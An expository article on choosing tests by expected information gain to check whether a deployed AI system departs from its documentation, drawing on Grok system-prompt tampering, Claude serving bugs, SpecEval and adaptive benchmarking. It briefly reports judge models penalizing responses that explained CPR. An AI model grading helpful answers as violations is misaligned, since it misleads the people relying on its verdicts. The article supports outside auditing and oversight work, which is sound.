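# Expected information gain as a criterion for choosing tests of whether a deployed AI system departs from its documented model

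## Documented models, deployed systems and how they can differ

Expected information gain is a criterion for choosing experiments. Before collecting any data, an experimenter lists the hypotheses she takes seriously, gives each a probability, and works out what results to expect if it were true. She then ranks the available experiments by how much their results should change those probabilities on average. Statisticians call this approach Bayesian optimal design, and it suits any setting where observations take a lot of time or money.

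The *documented model* is the developer's published account of how its AI system behaves. The *deployed system* is what users actually query through a website or an API (an interface through which software sends requests and gets responses back). It consists of the neural network's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation), the numerical precision, the serving software and the sampling settings, which govern how the software draws each word from the probabilities that the network computes. An outside evaluator with a limited number of queries wants to know whether the deployed system still fits the documented model. A *test* is whatever the evaluator picks before seeing a response, usually a prompt.

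"Model" has two meanings in this field. Engineers use it for the AI system itself, as in "language model", while statisticians use it for a description that assigns probabilities to data. The evaluator's *assumed model* is a statistical model made up of all her hypotheses about the system, their prior probabilities and the responses each one predicts. The documentation may be wrong about the system, which is what she wants to find out. Separately, her hypotheses may leave out what the system really does, in which case a criterion computed from them can lead her to choose the wrong tests.

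### Departures on record

Changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, altered its behaviour three times in 2025. In February users noticed a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company reverted the change once people pointed it out. In May Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on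 May 14, that had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts from then on on GitHub, a public code-hosting site.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 reactivated deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers found the lines responsible through ablations, removing pieces of the prompt and watching what changed. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that this line does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone could catch the February change by reading the prompt, but the July change was visible only in Grok's behaviour because the published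 prompt did not match the one in use.

Three infrastructure bugs affected Anthropic's Claude models in the summer of 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed copy of the company's engineering postmortem, reports that this happened to about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, and to a much higher share after a routine load-balancing change on August 29. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the same figure. The second bug was a misconfiguration that occasionally gave high probability to tokens (the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time) that should almost never appear,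 which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The third was a compiler fault. Parts of the computation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, which gave conflicting results for the most probable token and sometimes removed that token from consideration.

In its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic dated the first bug from August 5 to September 4 and credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. For weeks, the company's own benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the problems users reported. McAllister gives several reasons. The evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that went wrong. The compiler fault was also intermittent, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

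In April 2024, users were already complaining that Claude 3 had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran exactly the same software: "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may well have been true at the time, but the trouble in 2025 came from the infrastructure around the file.

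A newer case shows that an evaluator's findings can depend on where she tests. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the reports to three changes. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A caching bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A new line in the system prompt capped the length of Claude's messages, and scores fell by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set that the company ran only afterwards. None of these changes affected the API, so an evaluator who tested only there would have missed the problems in Claude Code.

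### What documentation predicts about a single response

Documentation comes in at least three kinds, and they differ a great deal in how much they commit the developer to.

Published *reference weights* commit the developer to the most. The evaluator can run the weights herself and read off the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying along the sequence gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

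$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Many services sample only from the most probable tokens, up to a cumulative probability of, say, 0.99, and discard the rest. A single response containing a token from well inside the discarded part is then enough to show that the documented configuration did not produce it. A stray Thai character in an English answer would be evidence of this sort. For Claude, only Anthropic could calculate whether the token fell in the discarded part, because it does not release the model's weights.

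The weights alone don't determine these probabilities, however. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that host other developers' openly released models. It describes an advertised service as a list of five items: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the decoding and serving settings, and the API conventions, such as the format in which the system calls outside tools. A customer can't observe these items directly and sees only text and provider-controlled metadata. If the text doesn't fit the advertised description, she can reject the list as a whole, but she can't tell from the text alone which item is false or whether the change was deliberate.

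A *behavioural specification* is a written statement of how the system should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. It divides responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gives no probabilities within either group. For example, under the Model Spec, refusals should typically take up no more than a sentence. A two-paragraph refusal is some evidence that a system departs from this guideline, but it is unclear how strong, because "typically" allows an unspecified number of exceptions.

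*Reported evaluation results* are numerical, but they are averages. Suppose a developer reports that its system refuses 95% of the harmful requests in some benchmark. If an evaluator draws a prompt at random from that benchmark and uses the same settings, the predicted probability of refusal is 0.95. If she picks the prompt deliberately, the figure gives little basis for predicting the response, since the system might always refuse 19 of every 20 prompts and never refuse the twentieth. Choosing prompts to be informative therefore takes her outside the conditions under which the figure holds. The figure also has sampling error. On a benchmark of 100 items, its standard error is about two percentage points.

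To turn a sentence in a specification into a probability that can be tested against responses, the evaluator has to choose the population of prompts it applies to, decide which responses count as violations, and assign a violation rate. Even "never" has to be given a rate above zero, because otherwise a single violation in a million conversations would refute the document, and the evaluator would learn nothing from refuting it. $M_0$ denotes the documentation stated as probabilities in this way.

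The violation rate that the evaluator assumes can determine whether a result counts against the documentation. Suppose she sends 20 prompts and gets 4 violations. If she has read the sentence as allowing a violation rate of 1%, the chance of 4 or more is about 4 in 100,000, and the documentation looks plainly false. If she has read it as allowing 10%, the chance is about 13%, and 4 violations are unremarkable. The developer published the sentence, but the evaluator chose the rate, so a mistake in the rate is her error and not an error in the documentation.

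### SpecEval and the errors of the judge

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt so far to test AI systems against written specifications. It splits three documents into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution, and 23 from Google DeepMind's 2022 rules for Sparrow, an earlier dialogue system. Language models then fill three roles. The test-maker takes a statement, thinks up situations in which it would matter, and writes prompts to probe it. The candidate, which is the system under audit, responds. The judge reads the statement, some examples of good and bad responses, and the candidate's response, then decides whether the response adheres to the statement. The team ran 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, on 16 models from six developers.

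The main measure, three-way consistency, sets a modest requirement that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own specification when the same model acts as judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The best single models scored slightly higher, with 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 79% for GPT-4.1. A model might grade itself leniently or miss the same problems as judge that it missed when responding, but scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar.

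These compliance rates describe a selected set of prompts, so Claude's 0.816 doesn't mean that it broke its constitution in 18% of ordinary conversations. A judge scored results from 1 to 5 during the test-maker's search for prompts, and Ahmed and colleagues then picked prompts spread evenly across those scores to collect both compliant and non-compliant responses. Google's rate has a further problem because it measures Gemini models against rules that DeepMind wrote for a different system.

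The judges also made mistakes. Under one statement in the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, but with a disclaimer and generic advice. Nearly every model scored badly on it. The researchers read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had marked responses down for actually helping. In one example, several models failed because they explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to judges that applied the wording too narrowly and missed its intent, and to wording that invited the error. One could equally argue that the judges read the statement correctly and that the statement is bad. Either way, the low score is poor evidence that the models ignore danger.

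So what the evaluator observes is a verdict about a response, and the probabilities in her assumed model have to be probabilities of verdicts. Let $r$ be the true rate of refusal, $s$ the chance that the judge recognises a real refusal, and $f$ the chance that it mistakes compliance for refusal. The rate of "refused" verdicts is then

$$r s + (1 - r) f$$

If the true rate is 95% and the judge errs 5% of the time in each direction, the expected measured rate is 90.5%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would see a shortfall of 4.5 percentage points in a system that behaves exactly as documented, and more queries would only make her surer of the wrong figure. Correcting for a single judge error rate probably won't be enough, because mistakes like the CPR one cluster on particular statements. She needs human labels for at least a sample of verdicts on each kind of test.

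### How large a difference counts

A null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test is designed to reject. In research on detecting changes behind an API, the usual null is that nothing has changed. For example, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test whether a system's parameters are identical at two points in time. They aim to detect changes of any size and origin, including further training, new system prompts, a different choice of graphics chip, compiler optimizations and routing errors. This null suits an alarm meant to flag any change, but it is the wrong one for an evaluator who wants to know whether the documentation still holds, because a large service will often violate it without any substantive change.

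Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Two chips can therefore compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. When two tokens are nearly tied, the chips can pick different ones, and the rest of the response then diverges. Claude runs on three makes of hardware, and any provider may add replicas, update its software or batch requests differently from one hour to the next. McAllister notes that after Anthropic fixed the compiler fault, outputs could still differ slightly from before near the cutoff for rare tokens. Given enough data, a test of identity would therefore flag both the bug and the fix.

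A *departure* is a difference between the deployed system's behaviour and the documented model that exceeds a stated tolerance. There is a departure when $d(Q, P) > \delta$, where $Q$ is the distribution of the deployed system's responses, $P$ is the distribution under the documented model, $d$ measures the distance between them and $\delta$ is the tolerance. In the refusal case, $d$ could be the difference between the two refusal rates and $\delta$ could be three percentage points.

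The tolerance also determines how many queries the test needs. At the conventional settings of a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, distinguishing a refusal rate of 95% from one of 90% takes about 180 queries, while distinguishing 95% from 94.9% takes about 370,000. An evaluator who insists that the deployed system be "identical" to the documented model has to test for differences as small as the second.

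The evaluator also has to specify the prompts and the period over which the difference counts, as the Claude routing bug shows. Suppose the model refuses 95% of correctly routed requests and 75% of misrouted ones. (These numbers are invented; nobody has reported that the bug affected refusals.) With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the overall refusal rate is 94.84%, well within a three-point tolerance. With 16% misrouted, it is 91.8%, just outside. Yet users whose requests were misrouted reached the same faulty servers in both periods, and kept reaching them, because a conversation that had once gone to the wrong server tended to stay there. This also means the evaluator can't treat queries in the same session as independent, since twenty of them may all reach one server and tell her about as much about the others as a single query would.

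Wu and colleagues treat a hosted service as a process that varies over time. They measure its average divergence from the reference and, separately, the worst divergence a user should expect over several periods of use. A service with a low average can still have a high worst case. They add that a service can diverge from the reference without performing worse. Across seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models, neither measure was closely related to accuracy on a set of hard science questions, but services with larger worst-case divergence tended to succeed less often on long command-line tasks. Seven is a small sample, but the result is plausible because an intermittent fault has more chances to occur during a long task.

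Some changes that hurt users aren't departures from the documented model. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, it told users in a dialog inside the product. The documentation changed with the system, so an evaluator comparing the two should have found that they agreed. The caching bug, by contrast, departed from what the company had designed and described.

### From a response to a revised belief

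The remaining ideas fit into one small example. A system's documentation reports that it refuses 95% of the requests in some class of harmful prompts. The evaluator considers two *hypotheses*. Under $H_0$ the deployed system refuses at the documented rate. Under $H_1$ somebody has altered the system prompt and the rate has fallen to 75%. Her *prior*, the probability she gives each hypothesis before testing, is 0.9 for $H_0$ and 0.1 for $H_1$. She draws a prompt at random from the class and sends it. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the response she gets if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the results sum to one, which gives the *posterior*:

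$$P(H_1 \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(y \mid H_0)\,P(H_0) + P(y \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}$$

If the system complies, the posterior for $H_1$ is 0.025 / (0.045 + 0.025), or about 0.36.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of refusal | Chance of compliance | Posterior after a refusal | Posterior after compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $H_0$: as documented | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
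| $H_1$: altered prompt | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. It is calculated as $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ and measured in bits; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has none. Her prior has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A refusal lowers it to 0.40, but compliance raises it to 0.94, because she had been fairly confident and no longer is. She has still learned something from the compliance, so the drop in entropy after a single response is a poor measure of how much she learned from it.

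*KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) does better. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is the average, taken under $p$, of the logarithm of their ratio:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. If $p$ is the posterior and $q$ is the prior, it measures how much a response has changed her beliefs. Compliance gives 0.34 bits, while a refusal gives only 0.003 bits because she expected it.

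The same formula can compare the responses that two hypotheses predict. With $H_1$'s response probabilities as $p$ and $H_0$'s as $q$, it gives 0.32 bits, which means that if $H_1$ is true, each query shifts the odds in its favour by 0.32 bits on average. Her prior odds of nine to one against $H_1$ amount to 3.2 bits, so she should expect to need about ten queries to reach even odds. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.21 bits. The judge's 5% error in each direction also reduces the 0.32 bits per query to 0.19, and a verdict of "complied" then raises the probability of $H_1$ only to 24%.

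Sorting responses into "refused" and "complied" also discards information. Grouping outcomes can never raise the KL divergence between two distributions, a general result that Wu and colleagues rely on when they bin responses into categories. Grouping can also reduce the divergence to zero. For example, a system that still refused 95% of the time but had begun to lecture its users would appear to match its documented model on this test.

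She has also considered only two hypotheses, and both may be wrong. Suppose the system in fact refuses 88% of the time. That is a departure by the three-point tolerance, but it matches neither $H_0$ nor $H_1$, a condition statisticians call *misspecification*. Bayes' rule will still return a posterior. Because 88% is closer in KL divergence to 95% than to 75%, the posterior will concentrate on $H_0$ as she runs more queries, and she will end up nearly certain that the documentation is right.

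## Expected information gain and the tests it selects

In the refusal example, compliance would shift the evaluator's beliefs by 0.34 bits and a refusal would shift them by 0.003. She has to pick a prompt before seeing the response, so she averages the two shifts, weighting each by how likely she thinks that response is. Under her assumed model, a refusal is 93% likely (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75), so the average is 0.93 × 0.003 + 0.07 × 0.34, or about 0.027 bits. This is the *expected information gain*, or EIG, of sending that prompt. Under the EIG criterion, she chooses the prompt with the highest EIG.

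Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived the measure from Claude Shannon's information theory. He meant it for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world and not to reach a decision. Let $\theta$ be the unknown (here, which of $H_0$ and $H_1$ is true), $x$ the test and $y$ the response. Then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, D\big(p(\theta \mid y, x)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

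where $p(y \mid x) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, x)$ is the probability of the response averaged over all her hypotheses.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of posterior to prior, $p(\theta \mid y, x)/p(\theta)$, equals $p(y \mid \theta, x)/p(y \mid x)$. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \sum_\theta \sum_y p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta, x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

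Information theorists call this quantity the *mutual information* between the unknown and the response. It is symmetric, so the response tells her as much about the unknown, on average, as the unknown would tell her about the response. Splitting the logarithm therefore gives two differences of entropies with the same value. Writing $\mathbb{H}$ for entropy, to keep it apart from the hypotheses:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{H}[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_y\,\mathbb{H}[\theta \mid y, x] = \mathbb{H}[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{H}[y \mid \theta, x]$$

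The difference in the entropy of $\theta$ is the average drop in her uncertainty about the hypotheses. In the refusal example, that uncertainty falls from 0.469 bits to an average of 0.442, again a drop of 0.027 bits. Seeing the system comply would raise her uncertainty, but the average over possible responses can't rise. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) note in their survey *Optimal experimental design* that EIG is never negative and is zero only when the response is independent of the unknown. EIG averages over the responses her assumed model predicts, which may not be the ones the system gives.

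### Why the logarithm

Entropy is one of many ways to measure uncertainty, and Lindley's original argument did not show why an experimenter should prefer it. In decision theory, the experimenter assigns a value to each possible outcome and chooses the experiment with the highest expected value, but scientists rarely know these values. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, avoided this problem by treating the report of one's beliefs as the decision.

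Suppose the evaluator has to publish a probability for each hypothesis and receives a score once the truth is known. The score should be *proper*, meaning she does best on average by publishing what she believes. It should also be *local*, meaning it depends only on the probability she gave to the hypothesis that turned out to be true. Bernardo proved that a smooth score with both properties has to be the logarithm of that probability, up to constants that don't affect the choice of test. With this score, the improvement she should expect from running a test equals the test's EIG. In the refusal example, compliance raises her probability for the altered prompt from 0.10 to 0.36. If somebody did alter the prompt, her score rises by 1.84 bits, and if nobody did, it falls by 0.49 bits. The average of these changes, weighted by her new probabilities, is the KL divergence of 0.34 bits.

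Locality is the weak point in Bernardo's argument. The blog post *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, which shares its title with Bernardo's paper, works through the proof and concedes that locality is harder to motivate than properness. Locality also excludes no scoring rules when there are only two hypotheses, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. The argument therefore does not single out the logarithm for an evaluator who asks only whether the system has been altered.

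An evaluator who faces a definite decision can use that decision's losses instead of EIG to choose tests. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) sets out the general result that every loss function defines its own measure of uncertainty, and EIG corresponds to Shannon entropy. Suppose the evaluator will raise an alarm only if she thinks an altered prompt is more likely than not, and she has one query left. Even if the system complied, her probability of an altered prompt would rise only to 36%. The query can't change what she does, so it has no value for that decision, even though its EIG is 0.027 bits.

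### Confident predictions that conflict

Writing expected information gain as a difference in the entropy of the response, $\mathbb{H}[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{H}[y \mid \theta, x]$, makes it easiest to see which tests it selects. The first term is the tester's uncertainty about the response $y$ before she sends the prompt $x$. The second is the uncertainty she would still have, on average, if she knew which hypothesis $\theta$ was true. The difference is the part of her uncertainty that comes from not knowing the hypothesis. A test therefore scores well when the response is nearly certain under each hypothesis but differs between hypotheses.

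A tester thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system would answer a particular benchmark question (an *item*) correctly with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.1. The overall probability of a correct answer is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the tester knew whether the system was strong or weak, the entropy would be 0.469 bits. The item's expected information gain is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

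| Item | Strong system correct | Weak system correct | Entropy of the answer | Entropy left once $\theta$ is known | EIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharp | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Blunt | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.194 | 0.184 | 0.011 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

Both systems nearly always get the easy item right, so she learns almost nothing from asking it. She can't predict the answer to a coin-flip item, such as a request to name heads or tails at random, and knowing which hypothesis is true wouldn't help. An evaluator who chose prompts by how unpredictable the response was would rate the sharp item, the blunt one and the coin flip equally. Machine learning researchers who use EIG to choose training examples call it *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*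 (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is the same quantity applied to a model's parameters.

An evaluator's prior probability that a system has been altered can change which test ranks higher by expected information gain. For example, she might be choosing between two prompts. The documented system always refuses prompt A, while the altered system refuses it half the time. The altered system always complies with prompt B, while the documented system complies half the time. If she assigns a probability of 0.1 to an alteration, prompt A has an expected information gain of 0.19 bits and prompt B has 0.09. If she assigns 0.9, the figures swap. Two evaluators with the same hypotheses and the same list of prompts can therefore reasonably disagree about which to send if their priors differ.

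The criterion also doesn't account for possibilities that the tester's hypotheses leave out. If all the hypotheses predict the same response to a prompt, that prompt has an EIG of zero, even if the deployed system would respond quite differently.

### A formula for measurements with Gaussian noise

For one class of problems EIG has a simple closed form. Suppose the response is a number that depends linearly on the unknown,

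$$y = x\theta + \varepsilon$$

where the prior for $\theta$ is a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The test $x$ is a setting that the evaluator controls. For instance, $\theta$ might be the accuracy that a system loses per thousand tokens of added text, and $x$ the number of thousands she adds. The general formula for linear-Gaussian models in Huan and colleagues' survey gives a posterior variance of $1/(x^2/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2)$. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. Subtracting the posterior's entropy from the prior's gives

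$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{x^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The ratio $x^2\tau^2/\sigma^2$ compares the variation in the response due to the unknown with the variation due to noise. When the two are equal, the test's expected information gain is half a bit. A ratio of 3 gives one bit and a ratio of 15 gives two, so each further bit requires roughly doubling $x$. The expected gain is therefore always highest at the largest possible $x$, which here means adding as much text as the system accepts. This is a good choice of test only if the loss of accuracy is proportional to length up to that limit.

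The posterior variance depends on $x$ but not on the response, so in this setting she loses nothing by planning all her tests in advance. Repeating a test yields less information each time. At a ratio of 1, the first measurement yields 0.50 bits and the second 0.29.

If the noise is Gaussian and has the same variance for every test, the entropy left once $\theta$ is known is constant and can be ignored when comparing tests. *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali, 2015) uses this shortcut to choose where to sample pollutants at a contaminated site, by finding the locations where the predicted measurements vary most. The shortcut would work badly for language models because the randomness of their responses varies a great deal from prompt to prompt, and maximizing the spread of responses alone would favour prompts like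 the coin flip.

### Choosing tests one after another

An evaluator with many queries can use each posterior as the next prior and recompute every EIG. Under *greedy* selection, she sends the test with the highest EIG at each step. If the system has answered one sharp item correctly, the probability that it is strong is now 0.9, and a second sharp item has an EIG of only 0.21 bits because she can already predict the result fairly well. Expected gains add across steps, so the two items together have an EIG of 0.74 bits.

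Greedy selection can miss a test whose only use is to make a later test informative. In an invented case, requests reach one of two servers with equal probability, and a conversation stays on the server it first reached. Prompt A produces a different word on each server, whether or not anybody has altered the system. Prompt B draws a "yes" from the documented system and a "no" from the altered one on the first server, and the reverse on the second. Each prompt alone has an EIG of zero about the alteration. Sent in the same conversation, they settle the matter, which at even odds is worth a full bit. If she also had a blunt prompt worth 0.029 bits, greedy selection would send that one, and two of those are worth 0.057. (If her unknown included the server as well as the alteration, prompt A would be worth a bit by itself and greedy selection could find the pair, so a lot depends on which unknown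 she targets.)

Look-ahead selection instead compares whole plans, each of which specifies what to send next after every possible history of responses. The number of histories grows very fast. With 100 candidate prompts and two possible responses to each, there are 320 billion histories of length five. Rainforth and colleagues describe a way around this called deep adaptive design. Before the experiment, researchers train a neural network on many experiments, all simulated from the assumed model, to map the history so far to the next test. During the real experiment, the network picks each test almost instantly. In published comparisons it also collected more information than greedy selection, partly because it plans ahead and partly because it avoids approximate updates of the posterior along the way.

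### Why EIG is expensive to estimate

EIG takes a few lines of arithmetic to compute when there are two hypotheses and two verdicts. It becomes difficult when the response could be any paragraph of text and the hypotheses form a continuum, because $p(y \mid x)$ appears inside a logarithm, is an average over all the hypotheses, and has a different value for each response.

The usual remedy is *nested Monte Carlo*, a simulation inside a simulation. The outer loop draws $N$ hypotheses from the prior and simulates a response $y_n$ under each hypothesis $\theta_n$. For every one of those responses, the inner loop draws $M$ fresh hypotheses $\theta'_m$ and averages the probability that they give to it:

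$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_n, x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_n \mid \theta'_m, x)}$$

This takes $N \times M$ evaluations for a single test. With 1,000 outer draws and 32 inner ones, an evaluator whose hypotheses are variants of a language model must score a response 32,000 times to rate one prompt.

The estimate is also biased, and *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) shows that naive nesting can't avoid this. The logarithm of a noisy average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true value. Since the noisy average is in the denominator, the EIG estimate is too high on average. For the sharp item, whose true value is 0.531 bits, a single inner draw gives an average of 1.27 bits, which is more than the one-bit maximum for a right-or-wrong answer. Ten inner draws give 0.58 and a hundred give 0.54. More outer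 draws reduce the variance but not the bias. The bias also doesn't cancel when she compares tests, because it differs between them. For a coin-flip item it is zero with any number of inner draws, since every hypothesis gives the response the same probability.

Reducing both the bias and the random error takes a lot of computation. According to Rainforth and colleagues' review, the mean squared error on most problems falls no faster than the total number of evaluations to the power −2/3, and it reaches that rate only if $M$ grows in proportion to the square root of $N$. At that rate, cutting the typical error by a factor of ten takes about 1,000 times as much computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary simulation.

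Several methods improve on nested estimation. If a judge sorts responses into a few categories, the evaluator can sum over the categories and avoid nesting, as Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) did in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* for experiments with discrete outcomes. She can also fit an approximation to $p(y \mid x)$ once and reuse it for every response, so that the amounts of computation in the two loops add instead of multiplying. Tsilifis and colleagues maximize a lower bound on EIG that they can estimate without bias, but this means optimizing a different quantity. *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020) randomizes the number of inner draws to remove the bias from the gradient of EIG, which gives the direction in which to adjust a continuous setting. Prompts are discrete, so gradients are not much use for choosing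 between them. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) still describes EIG as often intractable and its nested estimates as biased and noisy.

### Fisher information and adaptive benchmarks

Some adaptive tests for language models choose their questions by a cheaper quantity, *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the distribution of responses changes when a parameter changes slightly:

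$$I(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y \mid \theta, x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

In the linear-Gaussian example, the Fisher information $I$ equals $x^2/\sigma^2$, so EIG is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \tau^2 I)$ and both quantities rank tests in the same order. For other models, the two rankings approximately agree when the prior is narrow. But Fisher information in those models depends on $\theta$, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, so she has to plug in a guess. Huan and colleagues call this "local" design and describe it as relatively crude, because it ignores her uncertainty about $\theta$ and may depend sharply on the guess.

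Adaptive exams for people have worked this way for decades. The theory behind them, *item response theory*, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

and the Fisher information of the item is $a^2 p(1 - p)$. It peaks at $a^2/4$ when ability equals difficulty, where the test-taker has an even chance of being right. This may seem to contradict the verdict on coin flips. But a true coin-flip item has a discrimination of zero, and so no information at any ability. An item with $a = 2$ has an information of 1 at its peak, because a slightly stronger test-taker would do noticeably better on it.

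The sharp item in the table fits this formula with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ if the strong system has an ability of 1.1 and the weak one −1.1. Suppose the evaluator's current guess is 1.1. If she chooses by Fisher information, she will pick an item with a difficulty of 1.1, which the strong system gets right half the time and the weak one about 1% of the time. That item is good for refining an estimate near 1.1, but it provides only 0.27 bits of expected information about whether the system is the strong one or the weak one, about half as much as the sharp item.

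Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this kind of exam to language models. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from existing results for 102 models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many points during training, for a total of 2,802 combinations of training checkpoint and benchmark. After each answer, their program re-estimates the model's ability and selects the remaining item with the highest Fisher information at that estimate.

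To judge the results, they compared a model's predicted rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that measures the same skill. With 10 randomly chosen items scored by plain accuracy, the two ranks differed by 20.0 places on average, compared with 10.1 for 10 adaptively chosen items. With 500 items, the difference was 9.1 places for random selection and 8.3 for adaptive selection. They also scored random items by estimated ability to separate the effects of scoring and selection. With 10 items, the scoring accounted for most of the reduction in rank difference. Adaptive selection mainly reduced the noise from one checkpoint to the next, and with 500 items it accounted for all of the reduction in that noise.

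Adaptive selection also rarely picks mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination because strong models do no better on them than weak ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. The method is less reliable for a model better than all 102 used to fit the item parameters. Items that none of those models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so once a stronger model reaches them, which it soon does, the parameters can't be used to rank them by difficulty.

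*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, which applies the same idea to finished models, with item parameters fitted to more than 3,000 of them. Its formula adds a third parameter for the chance that a weak model gets an item right anyway, for example by guessing. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying on one type of question. It gives at least 30 items and at most 500, and stops within that range once the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a threshold.

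On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ATLAS used an average of 41 items instead of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole set by an average of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. Estimates from 100 random items had an error of 0.240. The advantage looks smaller when the estimates are converted back into accuracy, with an error of 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random items, though ATLAS used fewer than half as many items.

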